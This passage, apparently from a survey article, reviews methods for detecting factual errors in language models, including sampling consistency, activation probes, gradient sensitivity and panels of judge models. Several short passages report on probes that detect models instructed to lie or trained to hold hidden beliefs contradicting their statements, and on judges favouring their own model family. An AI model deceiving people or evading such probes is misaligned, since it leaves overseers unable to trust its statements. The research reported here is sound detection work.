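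Self-consistency separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Raising the temperature to 1 made the answers vary more but increased the AUROC by only about 0.01. Mean token probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen, even though it was above 0.95 for every answer in the test.

These figures are consistent with those of Janiak and colleagues, who tested the same trained version of Mistral 7B and found an average AUROC of 0.71 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues included all of the model's answers, while Huang and colleagues included only the most confident ones. By the main count, confident errors made up about 11% of Mistral's errors and between 5% and 16% for the five trained models. Repeated sampling can therefore work reasonably well overall and still fail on the errors that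 users are least likely to question.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can make the next one look certain. If a model states the wrong university for a scientist and then names the scientist's supervisor, repeated samples may all name the same well-known professor from that university, because each sample continues text that contains the false claim.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this effect in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude, with web search, split the answers into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the later ones. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were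 also far more later claims, 10,900 compared with 2,858.

A claim was also more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. Chakrabarti measured this in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics about which a model knew almost nothing. For the smallest model, 80% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were unsupported, compared with 74% of those that followed a supported one, so the risk was 1.08 times as high. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were half and 29%, and the risk was 1.71 times as high.

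The drop in entropy means that later errors produce a weaker warning, but how many a checker would miss also depends on the entropy of the supported claims around them. The labels are also uncertain, since nobody checked a sample of Claude's verdicts by hand, and an unsupported claim can be true. The entropy results cover only one family of small open models.

Chakrabarti cites earlier research in which models defended false statements that they could recognise as false when asked about them separately. A checker might therefore do better by turning each claim into a question and asking it without the preceding text. A question about the scientist's supervisor would also have to leave out the invented university, because mentioning it would reintroduce the false premise.

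### Detecting guesses

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether these signals follow correctness or consistency. They gave 16 open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in several versions, such as with the options reordered. Each model's accuracy barely changed between versions, but many of its individual answers did. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time in every version, yet it changed its answer on about 60% of the questions.

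The researchers then took four detection scores, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, and averaged each score for each model. Testing the four scores on three sets of questions gave 12 comparisons. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths and misconceptions, none of the four scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers. The models are old, and because the test used averages, it doesn't show how well a score would rank individual answers. But the results fit the other evidence that these signals mainly detect guessing.

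Comparing a model's sampled answers can catch errors that come from guessing, such as an invented birthday or dissertation title. When a model assigns similar probabilities to several dates, its samples tend to differ, and a checker can flag the answer without knowing the true date. It will also flag some correct answers, including lucky guesses and facts the model recalls only some of the time. A system could look these up, which takes time, or decline to answer, which makes it less useful, but neither misleads anyone.

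Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can repeat the same error. If it has learned from several websites that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, it may give that wrong year every time. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are false, and it repeats 6 of the false ones consistently. A checker that flags answers that vary between samples would catch the other 4 false answers, along with 9 true ones. Of the 87 answers that pass, 6 are false, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 7%. Taking more samples from the same model would not help the checker find those 6.

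## Signals inside the model

A model could compute a false answer differently from a true one even when it repeats both equally consistently. Several checkers look for this difference in the numbers the model produces as it reads or writes a sentence.

### Activations and probes

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer recalculates a token's list from its current numbers and those of the tokens before it. The lists the layers produce are the model's activations. In "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can therefore depend on the whole sentence.

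A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from activations. They usually build one as follows:

1. They collect statements with a label of true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true).
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token.
3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from those numbers.
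4. They test it on a new topic, to find out whether it learned anything more general than the training topics.

The simplest classifier is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives the total, which σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a number between 0 and 1. If h is (2, −1), w is (1, 0.5) and b is −0.5, the total is 1 and p is about 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations per token.

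The probe relies on human judgement for its labels. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false. Researchers need more labels to test the probe, but it can then score new statements without a person. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe learns to predict the labels, so it can learn to predict truth only if the labels are right. They also note that researchers can only use statements with uncontroversial labels, which rules out "France is hexagonal".

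### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained an influential early probe, SAPLMA, on about 6,000 statements covering six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by putting a random wrong detail into a true one, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". SAPLMA is a small neural network, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. It averaged 83% accuracy with Llama 2 7B and 71% with OPT-6.7B when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, using the best layer for each model. Guessing would score about 50%, and asking a model directly whether a statement was true gave at most 56%.

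Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and then made the test harder. The original statements included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", an error that a language model is unlikely to make. When they chose false details to which Llama 2 assigned about the same probability as the true ones, the best layer's accuracy was 74% to 77%, depending on the training data. They then used the models' own answers to trivia questions, keeping only questions that a model got right in about half of ten attempts. Accuracy fell to 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT.

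The trivia test is closer to a checker's real task, but it is unusually difficult. Its true and false answers come from the same questions, so a probe can't do well just by recognising hard questions. The test also excludes questions that a model gets wrong every time, so it doesn't show how SAPLMA handles repeated errors.

### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in the activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It turns "Are cats mammals?" into one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. It then adjusts the activations so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves should not separate the two groups, and trains a probe to give the pair probabilities p⁺ and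 p⁻ that minimise this loss:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss depends only on the two probabilities, so it can be computed without knowing whether cats are mammals.

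CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. A probe trained on one task, such as classifying film reviews, often worked on unrelated tasks.

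These tests of CCS used some labels. Swapping true and false doesn't change the loss of a probe whose probabilities add up to 1, so the researchers used labels to score both versions and kept the more accurate one. They also describe a way to choose between the versions that, in principle, needs no labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried both approaches on LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations. CCS reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe mostly detected whether a sentence contained a negation. At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, although about half of each group was true.

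Logical consistency can't single out truth, because other properties are consistent too. For example, the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after CCS removes the difference between the "yes" and "no" wording, the most prominent remaining difference in the activations need not be knowledge.

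The probes trained with labels also failed on negations. One scored 82.6% on scientific statements but 40.8% on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on negated statements was 37.3% at two other layers. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Training on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on negated scientific ones to between 53% and 60%.

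### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on answers that models had written freely. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA, a probe at those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. With Llama 3 8B, the three figures were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79, so probing at the answer tokens helped much less.

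A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. With no answer to assess, it could only predict whether the model was likely to get that question right, and this accounts for much of the signal.

Orgad and colleagues also report that activations can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, even when the model usually answers incorrectly. In such cases, a probe could find errors that repeated sampling misses.

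### Detecting invented names as they appear

Most probes judge a whole answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a probe that scores every token as a model writes. It detects invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

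Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by searching the web for each entity. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84%. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Claude could also mark an entity as lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted these cases as hallucinated, so the probe learned to predict missing support as well as falsehood.

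The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The "adapted" probe also trains small additions to the model's layers, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

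The medical questions and mathematics problems were not in the training data. These are good results, but an AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine entities in long factual answers, the adapted probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 90 genuine entities and 10 invented ones, the probe would flag about 9 genuine and 7 invented.

Obeso and colleagues also made the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. On a set of difficult questions, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probe can also miss a false connection between real things, such as "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which contains no invented name.

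### How well probes carry over

Probes often work on new subjects if the task stays similar, as Obeso and colleagues' medical results show. They transfer less well when the type of task changes. Orgad and colleagues found that probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, they were no better than token probabilities. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe only on short trivia answers, its AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of a probe trained on long ones.

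A probe can lose most of its signal when it is tested in a different language. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used activations to predict which questions models of up to 72 billion parameters would fail. Probes trained and tested in the same language had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, but those trained in English and tested in Chinese, or the reverse, scored only 0.54 to 0.60.

Most evidence on larger models concerns lies, which are easier to produce on demand than honest mistakes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The probes did much worse on models Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. It is uncertain whether probes for factual errors also improve with scale. Obeso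 and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on long answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.87 on long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What probes detect

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe has found. Burns and colleagues think models may represent truth the same way across tasks. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also argues that truth has a simple linear structure in activations. The paper tries to remove obvious clues from its data. For example, it draws the false countries in statements about cities with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a country's name alone doesn't reveal whether a statement is true.

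On the competing view, a probe detects something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiarity, successful recall or common opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most people". A probe for any of these would score well on a test made of well-known facts and random falsehoods, but would fail on a misconception the model had learned from its training text.

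Researchers could test whether a probe detects truth or familiarity by comparing its scores for falsehoods that appear often in the training text with its scores for truths that appear rarely. A probe that detects truth would score the rare truths higher, while one that detects familiarity would score the common falsehoods higher. Experiments so far cover only parts of this comparison.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," which is false but made of familiar material. Their results are evidence against those particular probes having found truth, but they don't show that the model has no representation of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on negation, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates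 the two.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* addresses a different confusion, between the correct answer and the model's output. If the model is truthful in all the training examples, the two are always the same, so the training data can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. The paper recommends including examples in which the model says something false. Its own probes, trained on truthful examples from a game, followed the correct answer at the middle layers even when the model lied, but their predictions reversed at later layers.

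*Knowing Without Naming* compared its probe with a much simpler predictor, the share of five other models that failed the same question. The simpler predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the probe. The paper concludes that the probe mostly detected how difficult the question was for models in general. Difficulty helps predict errors, but it is a property of the question, so it can't show which of two answers is true.

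Probes also seem poor at catching falsehoods that a model has absorbed as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected 96% to 100% of cases in which a model knowingly lied, but missed a model that believed what it said. An honest factual error is more like the second case, because the model has no correct answer to hide.

Even a better probe could not detect an error that all the relevant training text repeats. Suppose every training document that gives an opening year for the Bob Marley Museum says 1987. The model would have the same activations whether the museum opened in 1986 or 1987, so a probe would give the same score either way and be wrong in one case. If some documents gave the correct year, the activations might reflect the conflict, and a probe could detect it. On present evidence, probes can reveal conflicting or poorly learned information,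 but nobody has shown that they can reliably identify a falsehood that a model has learned as thoroughly as a fact.

### Gradient sensitivity and stubborn errors

Another method disturbs the model's computation and measures the effect. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) applied it to confident, repeated errors, which they call "stubborn hallucinations". They suggest that a model learns most facts from many different contexts, so its answers about them don't depend on exact parameter values. A memorised error might come from a few noisy examples and be more fragile, even if the model states it just as confidently.

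Their method measures fragility with gradients. A gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, how much a tiny change in it would affect the model's loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who directed *Inception*.
2. A separate program picks out the main name in the answer, so that words like "was directed by" don't affect the result.
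3. The method computes the gradient g for that name, using only the parameters in the model's last block of layers.
4. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes a new gradient, g′.

The score is S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), where ‖g‖ is the size of the original gradient and cos(g, g′) is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If ‖g‖ is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.2. If noise reduces the cosine to 0.3, the score rises to 1.4, which makes the answer more suspect.

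The method's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 on all answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with the highest scores on arithmetic problems. Liew and colleagues also ran a harder test, using only questions to which a model gave consistent answers in five samples. On these questions, their method's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Their method ranked first in all six comparisons, but its lead over the next best method ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.12.

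This is encouraging evidence that some repeated errors can be detected from signals inside the model. The explanation is less well supported than the result, because the theorem behind the method assumes that the original gradient is zero, which would make every score zero. The paper describes the results as stable when the amount of noise changes, but on one set of questions the AUROC varied from 0.69 to 0.80. The labels come from an automatic measure of how similar an answer is to the reference, and the study doesn't compare its method with a trained probe such as SAPLMA.

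Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare facts, because a model may also have memorised these from a few examples. By the same reasoning, it may miss popular misconceptions, since a false claim that appears in hundreds of different contexts in the training data should be as robust as a fact.

### Comparing internal signals with outputs

Studies of detectors usually differ in their models, questions and labels, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to questions from 17 datasets. They grouped the detectors by whether they use text alone, token probabilities or internal signals such as activations. The table shows average AUROCs for some of these detectors on eight sets of questions. MIND also uses activations, but it can be trained without labelled examples.

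| Detector | Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Text | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Probabilities | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
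| CCS | Activations | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

For each model, the best detector that used internal signals beat the best text-only detector by 0.07 to 0.18. But access to activations is not enough by itself. CCS often performed close to chance, and weak methods like it pulled down the group's average. Across all tasks, detectors with internal access averaged 0.659 for Llama 3.2 3B, slightly below the 0.661 for text-only detectors. For Qwen3 8B, they averaged 0.650, compared with 0.606 for text-only detectors.

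The best type of detector also depended on the task. When models had to choose and call software tools, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93. On summaries of news articles, it was between 0.57 and 0.67, and no detector exceeded 0.70 for any of the four models.

The design favours trained probes in one respect. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, so a probe like SAPLMA had already learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question. SelfCheckGPT and perplexity need no such training. A probe could lose part of its advantage on a new type of task. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, so its mistakes also affect the AUROCs.

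Outsiders can't run these internal methods on closed models. Someone who uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an ordinary service receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations or gradients. The developers could run probes and show users the scores, but users would have to trust the developers' tests.

An outsider can instead run a closed model's text through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognise correct statements. The leading closed models probably know much more than these open ones, so the AUROC could drop further on their text.

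## Agreement between models

A user who can't inspect a closed model's activations can still ask another model, called a judge, whether the closed model's answer is right. Judges are much cheaper than human reviewers, but they are also language models and may make the same mistakes as the model they check.

### How a judge model is set up

A developer sets up a judge by writing instructions and a list of possible verdicts, and often by supplying evidence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to questions, along with the YouTube videos it cited for them. They used three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, to check the claims. The judges received the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They also saw the rest of the answer, but only to work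 out what words like "it" referred to.

Each judge had to label the claim "supported" or choose one of six kinds of failure, including "contradicted", "overstated" (such as changing "might" to "is") and "unverifiable". According to one video, nail changes in a genetic disorder become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that they become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this claim "overstated", GPT-5.2 "unverifiable" and Grok "supported", although all three had the same instructions and transcript.

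Some systems also check whether the judge's reply is consistent. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), the judge gave a verdict on the claim and marked whether each passage supported or refuted it. A program accepted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge had marked at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day, but gave the verdict "supported". The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

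A judge without evidence has to rely on what it learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that giving a judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the proof of the error was entirely outside the text. The share fell by 10 points when the proof was entirely inside the text, though this drop came from tests on translations.

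Developers can combine several judges into a panel, which usually decides by majority vote. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even if the judges never flag the same claim as false. If each judge flags 5 of 100 claims, with no overlap, they agree on the other 90, so their raw agreement is 90%.

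Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. In the example, pₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If both judges had flagged three of the same claims, raw agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa to 0.58. If each judge had instead flagged half the claims, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

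In the YouTube audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok agreed on more than 96% of claims. Each model flagged only about 4% to 6% of them, so the two would have agreed on around 90% by chance.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested when language models should use tools such as web search, with a judge model verifying the claims in their answers. Three annotators reviewed 100 answers and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the judge's verdicts. Despite these high rates, the third annotator's agreement with the other two was close to zero once the researchers corrected for chance.

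The different rejection rates made a low kappa almost unavoidable. Per 1,000 verdicts, the first annotator rejected 3 and the third rejected 79. If they reviewed the same claims, their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.07, even if the third had rejected everything the first did. The third annotator may have found errors that the others missed or may have been too strict, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. Wu and colleagues describe the exercise as a limited check, not as evidence that the judge is nearly perfect.

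### How closely judges match people

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used a more informative sample, with roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, so a judge could not score well just by accepting nearly everything. The table compares the judges' verdicts with those of two human annotators and gives the range of rejection rates across the audit's three subject areas.

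| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | Claims rejected in the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 3.8–6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 12.2–18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 3.7–6.5% |

Part of the disagreement is about how much overstatement to accept. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter standard. Grok was more lenient and accepted 14 claims that annotator 1 rejected. The two annotators may also have had different standards, but they labelled different claims for this comparison, about 100 each, so annotator 1's may have been harder. They agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims that both labelled.

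The choice of judge greatly affected the audit's result. GPT-5.2 judged nearly one in five claims about general knowledge to be unsupported by the cited videos, while the other two judges put the figure at no more than about one in fifteen.

A judge can also agree with people much less on new examples than on those used to develop it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had judges score how faithfully texts expressed given facts. They refined the judge's instructions using DeepSeek V4 Pro and 540 texts that people had scored. DeepSeek's kappa with the human scores was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kimi K3's kappa was about 0.71 on both. In DeepSeek's scores, models' faithfulness was 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale when the given facts were false, compared with 0.05 points lower in Kimi's.

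### What agreement is worth

Whether two judges' agreement is good evidence depends on how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. If both judges fail on exactly the same claims, ρ is 1.

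Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts. The formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 both are wrong on 5.5% of claims. Two wrong judges always agree in this case, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
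| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |

Suppose two judges each mislabel 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, the second judge would disagree with 90 of the first judge's 100 errors, but only 45 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The correlated judges would also agree more often overall, on 91% of claims instead of 82%, so higher agreement can be a sign of shared errors.

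Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the models and the data. But the tests paired each false claim with a true one, so false claims were much more common than in most chatbot answers.

The pairs can also reveal some shared errors without labels. For example, 61 can't be both less than 72 and greater than 72, so a judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both statements, they share an error, and a program can count such cases without checking the arithmetic. But if both judges accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

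### Evidence that models share errors

Models that answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

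Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and models have biases, such as choosing option D less often, so a third may be too low a baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a baseline that holds fixed how many times each model chose each wrong letter. The comparison covered 46 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had answered.

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
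|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of getting at least this many matches by chance alone. The result for Opus is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but 12 questions are too few to show that its errors are independent of GPT-4.1's. The models were also confident in the errors they shared. On average, GPT-4.1 repeated its wrong answer in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%.

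Ding calls this comparison exploratory. It covered few questions, used only ten samples per question from each Claude model, and relied on an answer key that may contain mistakes. On one question, all four models chose D while the key gives B. If the key is wrong, the models agreed on the correct answer.

A much larger test of panels found the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels for the 1,000 sentence pairs came from majority votes of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

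9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong on 36.9% of pairs. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human annotators. But even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

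The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for the average member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still be a sensible way to avoid relying on a poor one.

Polling models for answers has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain from polling on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

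### Judges from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors only a little more independent. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which used probes to read the models' verdicts from their activations, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. In Kohli's panel, the most closely correlated judges were from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

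Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models choose the better of two answers. Because a strong model's answers deserve to win often, the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Judges also assigned higher token probabilities to their own family's text, and accounting for this familiarity reduced the measured effect by 61%.

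*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias in judging medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference in any of three model families after accounting for answer quality.

These studies concern preferences and rankings, so they don't show how often a judge accepts a false claim because a model from its own family wrote it. Kim and colleagues give more direct evidence. They used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with the grading model counted as correct. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted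 as wrong whenever the grading model had made a mistake.

### Whether evidence makes judges more independent

Outside evidence can correct an error that two models share. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-8B named Chad as the country with a plain green flag, and the larger Qwen3-14B agreed. After a web search, the judge rejected the answer because the search results showed that the flag had been Libya's. Other errors remained because the search did not find the relevant pages or returned text without the necessary fact.

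Retrieved passages help a judge less when no single passage contains the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about solar-cell research, some of which asked for a median or an extreme value across many papers. Even with eight retrieved passages, a leading model rejected about a third of the correct answers.

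In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave several open models the same evidence on 300 claims. A single small model acting as judge was right on 186. Asking it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority vote raised this to 196. The researchers also had some models propose quotations as evidence and another, the auditor, assess them. Using an auditor from a different model family made the verdicts no more accurate, and no more independent of the single judge's.

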